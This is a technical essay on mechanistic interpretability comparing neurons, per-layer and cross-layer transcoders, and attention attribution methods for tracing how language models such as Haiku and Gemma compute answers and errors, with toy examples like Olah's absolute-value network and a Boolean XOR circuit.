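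Some of the other features are clearly useful to a reader. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer, while the transcoder has features specifically for "red". Transcoders were also much better than neurons at representing pairs of words, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 such pairs, the researchers chose the best feature and the best neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the chosen neuron.

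Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when the researchers looked only at the strongest activations, but noticeably harder to interpret across the full range of activity. An error that depends on moderately active neurons would therefore be harder to explain with a neuron graph.

### Two ways to imitate an MLP

A transcoder can imitate an MLP's output closely without preserving the model's predictions, and the reverse can also happen. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the first kind of success reconstruction and the second replacement. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

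$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2},$$

where $y$ is the MLP's output, $\hat y$ the imitation and $\bar y$ the average output. A value of 0 is perfect, and always giving the average output would score 1. To measure replacement, they substitute the imitations for the MLPs and compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones, using a measure called KL divergence.

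Keeping only the most active neurons at each layer of Gemma 3 4B gave an FVU above 1 and poor predictions. Adding a linear map at each layer, trained to correct the kept neurons' output, brought the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, but the FVU remained much higher than with transcoders. The same pattern appeared in other models.

If this comparison is fair, much of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. But the linear maps had an advantage, because the researchers trained them partly to reduce KL divergence, while the transcoders had no such additional training. The corrected neurons are also no longer just the model's own parts, which weakens the argument that they stay closer to the model.

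In this terminology, the replacement score of an attribution graph measures reconstruction, despite its name. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared it across graphs with the same L0, the average number of active units per token, on 30 short prompts. At an L0 of 10 to 100, the range they consider practical, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A graph that included every neuron would score 1 by definition but would be unreadable.

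These mixed scores support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. A well-trained per-layer transcoder can still explain more than the same number of neurons, but using a transcoder does not guarantee this.

### Why neurons did badly in one study and well in another

The selection rule can determine which neurons are kept. In an invented example, one neuron has an activity of 5.0 in every sentence, while another has 0.4 when the subject is singular and −0.4 when it is plural. An activity threshold of 1 would keep the first neuron and discard the second. RelP with a contrasting prompt would do the reverse, because the first neuron doesn't change between the two sentences and so gets a score of zero. Only the second neuron can help explain why the model wrote "have" instead of "has".

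The two studies also treated the remaining neurons differently. In an attribution graph, whatever the selected units fail to reconstruct becomes error, whereas Arora and colleagues set the unselected neurons to their average over similar sentences. Those averages preserve most of what the sentences have in common, including that a verb should come next. The 200 neurons had to account only for the choice between two forms of the verb, which is far less than everything the MLPs contribute to a prediction.

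Neurons' success on agreement is therefore compatible with their poor scores in Anthropic's comparison. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran the most direct test, replacing the transcoder's features with neurons while keeping the same gradient-based method. Shabalin and Piotrowski's replacement-score comparison comes closer because it uses RelP to build the neuron graphs, but it mainly concerns per-layer transcoders. It remains unclear how a cross-layer transcoder would compare with well-chosen neurons on the same model and prompts.

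### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

Using neurons requires no additional training, and per-layer transcoders take considerably less compute to train than a cross-layer transcoder. For a 16-layer model, per-layer transcoders need 16 decoder matrices in total, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 136.

The *CLT-Forge* library trained a cross-layer transcoder of this kind for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Its dimensions imply about 20 billion weights, compared with about 4 billion for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Llama 3.2 1B itself has about 1 billion.

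Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, which is within reach of many university groups. The training data, which consists of the model's internal activations, would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but the library reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing the numbers at lower precision and compressing them. Its transcoders reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 across GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, in line with earlier cross-layer transcoders.

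The developers also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. They therefore still train for reconstruction, which Shabalin and Piotrowski found does not reliably indicate whether the replacement preserves the model's predictions.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer training method that addresses how a cross-layer transcoder distributes its active features across layers. For each token, the method ranks the features of all layers together, by activity multiplied by the length of the decoder vectors, and keeps the top 360. The paper tests it on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base against two other cross-layer transcoders, one that keeps ten features in every layer and one that uses JumpReLU.

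| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Features that were never active in a late stretch of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Ten features per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Letting the layers share a budget reduced the error by only about half a percentage point. The gap between JumpReLU and both TopK methods is larger, but Zhuo and colleagues trained JumpReLU with a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's. JumpReLU also needs careful tuning, so the 41.2% in the table may be due more to the difficulty of training it than to a limit on what it can achieve.

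The more useful gain may be speed. Each training step was 2.9 times as fast because the number of active features is fixed, which lets the software skip the decoder vectors of inactive features.

The remaining error varies by layer. With ten features per layer, the FVU exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and sharing the budget lowered it by only 1.3 to 1.6 points in those layers. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL suggested that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts. If Qwen3 works similarly, a transcoder would be least accurate in the layers where failures to recall facts are most likely to occur.

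### Choosing units for a particular error

Neurons are a good first choice when a researcher has a similar prompt that the model answers correctly and wants to know which parts of the network cause the difference in the answers. Like patching, RelP with a contrasting prompt can detect a unit that should have been active but wasn't. The same calculation would work with transcoder features, but neurons are available for any model whose weights are open.

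Neurons are also attractive when fine-tuning or editing has introduced the error. They are part of whichever version of the model the researcher is studying, so they can't become outdated as the transcoder did on the facts that Friedman and Song edited.

To understand an unfamiliar error, a researcher needs units with readable meanings. Transcoder features are easier to read than neurons, especially in early layers or when the error depends on a narrow concept such as a particular phrase. Per-layer transcoders suit questions about which layer went wrong, because each feature stands in for part of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder is more useful when the chain from prompt to answer is long and the researcher mainly wants to see which concepts it passes through.

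None of these comparisons tested how well the different graphs locate mistakes. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski computed their replacement scores on 30 prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly. A useful experiment would plant an error at a known place, as Friedman and Song did, and build all three kinds of graph for it. If a neuron graph and a transcoder graph both led to the same step, that step would be less likely to be a training artefact. But both kinds of graph hold attention patterns fixed, so they could lead to the same step and still miss an error that began with an attention head attending to the wrong word.

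## Whether the transcoder computes the answer the way the model does

Unlike the model's neurons, transcoder features come from a separate training process. That process rewards the transcoder for reproducing the MLP outputs accurately with few active features, but does not require it to compute those outputs the way the model does.

A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can have readable features and small errors and still be wrong about how the model gets from input to output. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that sparse autoencoders are less likely to mislead in this way, because they describe what a state contains, and an awkward description can still be true. Olah, a co-author of *Circuit Tracing*, writes that he underestimated this difference when researchers first adopted transcoders.

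### A feature for one repeated input

His example is a tiny network that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two units are enough for each entry $x_i$:

$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network on lists whose entries were either zero or random numbers between −1 and 1. The transcoder easily found the two units for each entry. He then added many copies of one list, $p$, to the training data. It has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else.

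When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that was active on $p$ and wrote $p$ to the output:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(w\,(p\cdot x)-b\big)\,p.$$

The features for the first three entries also changed, so that they no longer responded to $p$. The original network processes $p$ like any other list, but imitating it correctly takes three active features on $p$, while the new feature gives the same output by itself. This shortcut is an advantage only if the data repeat $p$ and the training penalises activity. In Olah's experiments, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether such a feature formed.

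Suppose that $w=1$ and $b=2$ (invented values). On $p$, the feature's activity is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first entry is lowered to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature's activity falls to 0.9, so the feature returns 0.9 for all three outputs. Someone who used this feature to explain the second output would wrongly conclude that it depends on the first and third entries.

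Real training text contains many repeated passages, so transcoders for language models could also learn features for single passages. But language models probably memorise some passages themselves, and a feature for one of those passages would correctly reflect how the model computes its answer.

### Matching how the output changes

The two computations agree on $p$ but respond differently to small changes around it. Their Jacobians, which list how much each output changes with each input, make this visible. For the first three entries at $p$, they are

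$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{feature}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore tried penalising the difference between the Jacobian of the original network and that of the transcoder. Computing full Jacobians for a real MLP would be extremely expensive, so he used a random vector $v$ and penalised

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2,$$

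which is equivalent on average and cheap to compute. In the toy model, this removed the feature for $p$, although the features for the three entries remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder can lower this penalty artificially by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. Such features add little to the sparsity penalty but have a large effect on the Jacobian. The tanh penalty makes this harder. A more basic difficulty is that superposition may make a perfect match undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, the MLP's Jacobian will have one strong component for the active concept and nine weak ones for the rest. The weak components are interference, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce them.

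Olah asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence, like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting. Measurements on real transcoders suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found only a weak match between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP in Gemma 3 4B. They also report that in late layers, the most active neurons alone matched the MLP at least as well as the full transcoder did. Superposition may make some of that mismatch harmless, but it is unclear how much.

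*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test where the correct answer was known. The vectors that transcoder features wrote to the output had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for autoencoder features. Learning the whole step from input to output therefore seems to help a transcoder find the right parts. But a similarity of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the comparison doesn't cover features that write to several layers.

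### Two steps that become one

Olah argues that a transcoder can't compute the answer very differently from the model, because it replaces the model one step at a time. At each step, it starts from the model's true state and has to produce the next true output with a single nonlinear function. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

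Early features in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to the output of a later layer, so they can supply the result of a later step without using the result of the step before it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that training encourages this.

The main example is a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew the correct circuit. The first layer has four neurons:

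$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. If someone removes this neuron, nothing in the network writes the final answer.

The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. The second per-layer transcoder read the four intermediate values and, like the network, was active only when the expression was true. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, none of its second-layer features was ever active.

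The transcoder computed everything with eight first-layer features. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when a pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding values. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. An attribution graph would show the inputs leading directly to $i$, although in the network $i$ depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

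Georg Lange, one of the researchers, argues that a transcoder is supposed to teach us how the original network solved the task. The original network took two steps, so in his view a single-layer explanation is wrong, even though a single layer can compute this function.

### Why extra decoders cost so little

A feature with activity $z$ incurs a sparsity penalty of $\tanh(c\,\|d\|\,z)$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If the feature writes to $N$ layers with decoder vectors of equal length $r$, then $d$ has length $r\sqrt N$, so writing to four times as many layers only doubles that length. The penalty less than doubles, because the tanh function flattens as its input grows.

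If a feature has $c\,r\,z=1$, its penalty is tanh(1), or 0.76, when it writes to one layer and tanh(2), or 0.96, when it writes to four. Four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 3.05. A TopK transcoder limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize the extra decoder vectors.

The researchers think the most promising change is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, so that the penalty grows with $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$. But the tanh function would cancel most of this increase for strongly active features. In the example, the penalty for writing to four layers would be tanh(4), which is just under 1 and still far below 3.05. This may be why an informal trial on Qwen 3 models did little to change how active features were distributed across layers.

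Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts, though a transcoder could still skip steps within those layers. It would also reduce the number of decoder matrices, from 3,240 to about 400 for an 80-layer model with a five-layer window.

A shortcut that replaces intermediate steps with a lookup table usually needs more features in total, which the penalty doesn't measure. The Boolean transcoder had more than enough, with 32 features per layer and only 16 inputs. A transcoder for a language model can't store every combination of words. Without a Texas feature, for instance, it would need separate shortcuts to Austin from Dallas, Houston, El Paso and every other city in the state. The cross-layer transcoders for Haiku and Gemma 2 did learn Texas features, so training doesn't remove every intermediate step.

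### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the incentive matters in language models, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on features in early layers. To test this, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly in otherwise the same way, the number of active features was similar across layers. So the contents of GPT-2's layers alone don't explain the imbalance.

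They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. (The number of prompts is 60 in the study's text but 45 in the caption to the results.) For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most probable next token, starting with features in the first layer. The total grew steadily with depth for the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers for the cross-layer transcoder.

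This second comparison is harder to interpret. The two sets of transcoders came from different developers, so they may differ in more than their architecture. The method also assigns each contribution to the layer where a feature reads the residual stream, not the layers where it writes, so a feature that the model computes early and then only amplifies would correctly count as early. The researchers acknowledge that a persistent feature and a shortcut can look identical, and their abstract describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

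One can distinguish the two cases by disrupting what an earlier layer passes to a later one. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same information, but should fail, as it does in the Boolean network, if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

Ameisen and colleagues compare per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features in layer 1. The shorter path lowers the risk that one missing feature will prevent a researcher from tracing the chain further back.

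But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and from then on features for the city and the country reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if it also happens in the underlying model, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful in this case. Whether it does is uncertain, because the evidence for it comes from the per-layer transcoders, and the paper's perturbation tests found broadly similar agreement with the underlying model for both kinds of transcoder.

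### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The MIT licence, which accompanies much open-source software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability. The two kinds of transcoder give very different explanations for this prediction.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes forms of the word "sell". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form. On this account, Gemma applies its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

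The cross-layer graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the features for lists of verbs. This graph suggests that Gemma simply looks up a memorised sentence.

The missing verb features were active in the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 new prompts without such lists. Steering the features in the negative direction at modest strength changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a made-up licence, the steering changed the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

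These experiments show that Gemma's output responds to a general representation of verb forms, even within the memorised text, so the lookup account is likely at least incomplete. They don't show how much that representation normally contributes. The researchers concede that Gemma may use a shallow lookup here and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

Olah's toy model makes this case harder to settle, because a transcoder might learn special features for heavily repeated text like the licence, whether or not the model treats that text specially. Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest case. That is a reason to be cautious about the lookup account, but a single licence can't establish how often the two kinds of graph disagree. Lange says the team is working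 on more cases.

### Whether different steps matter if the predictions are right

Some researchers would worry about unfaithfulness only when it leads to false predictions on new inputs. This is easy to test in the Boolean network by feeding it numbers other than 1 and −1.

Suppose the transcoder has a lookup feature with preactivation $a-b+c-d$ and a threshold of 3, and adds a quarter of the feature's activity to $i$. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the activity is 4, which gives the correct answer, 1. If $d$ changes to −0.5, the network computes $e=1$, $g=0.5$ and $i=0.5$, but the lookup feature gives 3.5/4, or about 0.88. The numbers for this feature are invented to illustrate how a shortcut that is perfect on the training data can fail just outside it.

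Lange welcomes such tests but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. If one model multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both are always right, no input will distinguish them. The difference still matters to someone tracing errors, because damage to a carrying step can affect only the model that has one. Interventions can reveal the difference, so if false predictions about interventions also count, the two positions are closer than they appear.

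### Different graphs of the same mechanism

Two graphs can also look different without either being wrong. Makou and colleagues found that their 75 circuits for copying a sequence were largely interchangeable, and concluded that discovery methods pick one of many equally valid circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models where switching off components had already shown that copying and recall relied on different parts, the tests found different circuits that did different things.

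So a difference in shape between a per-layer and a cross-layer graph isn't enough to show that one of them is unfaithful. The accounts of the licence differ more substantially, since only one implies that changing a general verb feature will change the answer. But Makou and colleagues compared circuits made of connections in the models themselves, so even when two circuits differ, both describe parts that exist. The same can't be assumed of transcoder features.

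Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the philosophical objection that an attribution graph directly explains the substitute model. It explains the original model only if the two are alike in the relevant way, just as an experiment on mice tells us about people only if mice and people are relevantly alike. Researchers judge that likeness by comparing outputs, so two different mechanisms that always give the same output in tests would count as equally faithful.

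Training requires slightly more than this suggests, because a transcoder has to match the output of every MLP, not just the model's final answer. But the Boolean transcoder met that requirement perfectly and still left out a step.

Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions reduce the problem. When researchers replace the Texas features with California ones, the original model answers "Sacramento", so the test could have exposed a false graph. But Šekrst and Geld think some of the problem remains, because the features that researchers change still belong to the transcoder.

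### Tracing an error past a missing step

A small change to the Boolean network shows how a skipped step can affect a diagnosis. Removing the −1 from the second layer, so that $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h)$, makes the network return 1 instead of 0 when $a$ and $b$ differ but $c$ and $d$ are equal. The first layer still works correctly, so the fault is entirely in the second.

A cross-layer transcoder could imitate this faulty network perfectly with four first-layer features, one for each intermediate value, that all write directly to $i$. The graph for the wrong answer would then run from $a$ and $b$ through a first-layer feature to the output. A researcher would look for the fault in the first layer, because the graph would have no second-layer nodes. Silencing neuron $e$ in the real network would correct this answer by breaking a step that had worked, so the experiment would seem to confirm the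 wrong location.

The graph would still be right that $a$ and $b$ led to the wrong answer. A cross-layer graph is therefore better evidence of which information in the prompt contributed to an error than of the layer or step where the error arose. It is weakest as evidence that the model did not take a particular step. The graph of Haiku's addition shows no carrying step, but this may be because Haiku adds without one or because the transcoder skipped it. In the Karpathy case, Haiku might check what it knows about his papers after recognising his name and before activating the known-answer features, and a shortcut in the transcoder could hide that check.

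Building a per-layer graph for the same prompt is a useful check on the cross-layer graph. If the per-layer graph contains an intermediate step that the cross-layer graph lacks, a researcher can disrupt that step in the underlying model and see whether the wrong answer changes. Patching can also reveal missing steps without a second transcoder. If changing an MLP's output has a large effect on the answer, but the cross-layer graph shows no active features in that layer, the graph has probably attributed that layer's computation to an earlier layer.

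## What frozen attention patterns leave unexplained

Comparing a cross-layer graph with a per-layer one can reveal a skipped MLP step. But both graphs freeze the attention patterns, so neither explains why an attention head attended to one token instead of another.

### What freezing makes possible

At position $q$, an attention head adds

$$\sum_k \alpha_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k$$

to the residual stream. Here $x_k$ is the stream at position $k$, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix of the head's OV circuit, and $\alpha_{qk}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $k$. The QK circuit computes a score for each position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

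If the attention weights can change, the effect of one feature depends on which other features are active, and there is no obvious way to divide the result among them. Freezing the weights removes this dependence, so the edges into a later feature can add up exactly to its preactivation. But the graph then leaves out everything the QK circuit does.

An invented example shows how much frozen attention patterns can leave unexplained. Suppose a head attends to two earlier words, with a score of 2 for the first and 0 for the second. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At full weight, copying from the first word would add 3.0 to the answer's logit and copying from the second would add nothing, so the head adds 0.88 × 3.0 = 2.64.

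Suppose that the first word would have scored only −2 without a certain feature, and that the head copies nothing from this feature to the logit. The feature's edge through this head is then zero, but removing the feature would reduce the first word's weight to 0.12 and the head's contribution to 0.36. Most of the contribution therefore depends on a feature that the graph shows as having no effect.

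### Aunt Sally and the end of the war

Ameisen and colleagues report that frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. One example is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that Haiku attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", which is also the last word of the prompt.

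Induction means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Even transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs can do it, and older methods could explain how. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards in explaining induction.

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku correctly answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B and to a feature active on the words after "(B)". It shows which option Haiku copied, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. Looking beyond the graph, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the researchers could only guess how they guided attention.

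If Haiku had answered C instead, the graph would presumably trace that answer to the letter C, and every step could look normal. Haiku might have marked 1865 as correct because it didn't know or couldn't retrieve the date, or it might have marked 1945 as correct and then attended to the wrong option. The default graph might not distinguish these two errors.

Misdirected attention may be a common fault. Tan and colleagues found benchmark failures in which a model had underweighted part of the prompt. Misdirected attention could explain some of these failures, but the researchers did not test this.

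The experiments that check the graphs have the same limitation. Ameisen and colleagues change features in the underlying model by constrained patching, but they keep all attention patterns at their original values. In the invented example, removing the feature under these conditions would leave the first word's weight at 0.88 and the logit unchanged. The experiment would therefore appear to confirm the graph's result that the feature has no effect, even though it does have an effect in an ordinary run of the model.

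To check for this problem, researchers can repeat the experiment while letting the attention patterns change. If removing a feature then has a much larger effect than it did with frozen patterns, the feature probably acts through attention.

### Breaking a score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to explain the scores themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head's score, before softmax, depends on the streams at two positions:

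$$s_{qk}=x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k.$$

Position $q$, where the head is gathering information, is the query side, and position $k$, where it might look, is the key side. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is fixed for each head. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_{qk}=\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j\big)+\text{bias and error terms},$$

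where $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on the query side, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ on the key side, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their decoder vectors. Each term is a QK attribution. It measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score, and all the terms together equal the score exactly.

With 100 active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and interpret the largest.

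Explaining a head's attention is useful only if one also knows what the head contributed to the answer. The researchers therefore compute head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

This is difficult in a graph made from transcoder features, because information can pass through a chain of heads between two features. If each layer has 16 heads, a signal that crosses ten layers can, at each layer, go through any one head or bypass them all. That gives $17^{10}$ routes, about two trillion, not counting the token positions it could visit.

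Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then

$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\big)\,\alpha^{h},$$

where $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature, and $\alpha^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the source's position. Each term in this sum is one head's loading. A researcher can pick an important edge, see which heads carried it, and then look up the feature pairs that made those heads attend there.

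This version makes attention easier to explain but MLPs harder, because the graph no longer uses transcoders. Without them, edges through an MLP are not linear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only very close to the original prompt. The researchers also tried adding sparse components for attention while keeping transcoders for the MLPs, but reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

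### What the pairs revealed

For "Aunt Sally", the new graph shows two steps in Haiku. At "Sally", a group of heads attends to "Aunt", mainly because features for first names on the query side match features for titles on the key side. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is marked as the name of an aunt or uncle.

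To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of selected heads. The OV circuits still received the original information. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and began to predict typical names for aunts. This is direct evidence that the features affect the answer by guiding attention.

The researchers had to intervene on about 3–10% of Haiku's heads to get this result. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later ones start doing so instead. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many. So besides hiding effects, freezing attention can make a group of heads look more essential than it is in an ordinary run.

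The mechanism is also less literal than matching one "Aunt" to another. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", one match links "Mary" to the word that followed it earlier, and an independent match links features for names of aunts and uncles. The textbook account of induction describes only part of this mechanism.

For the question about World War II, the attention scores depended on "correct answer" features on the key side. The heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported it.

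This explains why Haiku attended to B, but only partly explains how it identified 1945 as the right answer. The graph suggests that Haiku combined features linking 1945 to the end of the war with features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace this step further. If Haiku had chosen the wrong year, the new method might show that it had marked the wrong option as correct, but not why.

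An experiment with yes-or-no questions shows most clearly what a default graph can miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive strong input from similar features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carry that input. The heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, while discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit.

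In the question about yellow, the researchers suppressed a feature for yellow and added one for red on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No". Moderate strengths were enough, whereas many of the interventions on Haiku's hallucinations had to be far stronger than normal activity. This is therefore comparatively good evidence that the mechanism matters in ordinary use.

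The same heads seemed to check sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Haiku appeared to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart, and the researchers found no clear sign that it calculated the sum first. As with the missing carrying step, the calculation may have taken place without appearing in the graph. But if Haiku checks sums by a different method from the one it uses to produce them, it could accept a wrong sum that it would not have written itself.

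Kamath and colleagues also studied a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku normally completes with "grand". When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Their intervention created this error in the QK circuit. But all the unmodified answers in the study were correct, so the study doesn't show how well the method traces errors the model makes without intervention.

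### Why a high score may not be enough

QK attributions explain the score a head gives to a position, but the head's attention to that position also depends on the scores of other positions. A score of 5 gives a word a weight of 0.99 if the only other word scores 0, but 0.27 if the other word scores 6. A head could therefore give the right word little weight even though nothing had lowered that word's score.

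Kamath and colleagues have attributions for every position, including negative ones, but no automatic way to find the pairs that mattered most in this competition. If a researcher already knows which two positions to compare, the problem is simpler. Softmax implies that

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{q1}}{\alpha_{q2}}=s_{q1}-s_{q2},$$

so subtracting one set of attributions from the other explains why the head preferred one word. This resembles building a graph from the difference between two logits, and has the same requirement. The researcher must know where the model should have looked.

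The study also leaves open how word order affects Haiku's choices. If the story mentioned two aunts, for example, Haiku should usually choose the more recent one. Many models add positional information inside the attention calculation, where features in the residual stream can't account for it, so the method might not explain a simple attention error like naming the wrong aunt.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

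Individual heads may also be the wrong units to analyse. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse features that move information using a combination of a model's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that a single attention behaviour is often spread across several heads, so explaining one head at a time could miss the behaviour as a whole.

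Jermyn and colleagues also tried to replace the heads with a larger number of simpler ones, but found these difficult to train. They then tried learning matched query and key features, so that each query feature interacted with only one key feature, which would make the list of pairs much shorter. But with a reasonable number of active features, they struggled to get the normalized error in the attention patterns down to about 25%. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for almost all of the performance, and adding more features didn't help. They present all of these results as preliminary.

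Frozen patterns remained common in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen used them in their study of planning, and the September 2026 overview *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still lists attention routing as something these graphs do not explain. In their 2025 review of replications, Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models.

OpenMOSS, a research team that builds sparse replacements for parts of language models, developed an alternative for open models called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). It replaces an attention layer with many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and recovered a circuit for induction. The model was too limited to show more interesting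 behaviour.

OpenMOSS announced Complete Replacement Models in February 2026 on the project page for *Llamascopium*, its library for training such components. These models use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs of this kind that Neuronpedia added for Qwen3-1.7B in April. For each attention unit, a visitor can see which pairs of query and key features made it attend from one token to another. *Interp Explorer* uses the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas as its example.

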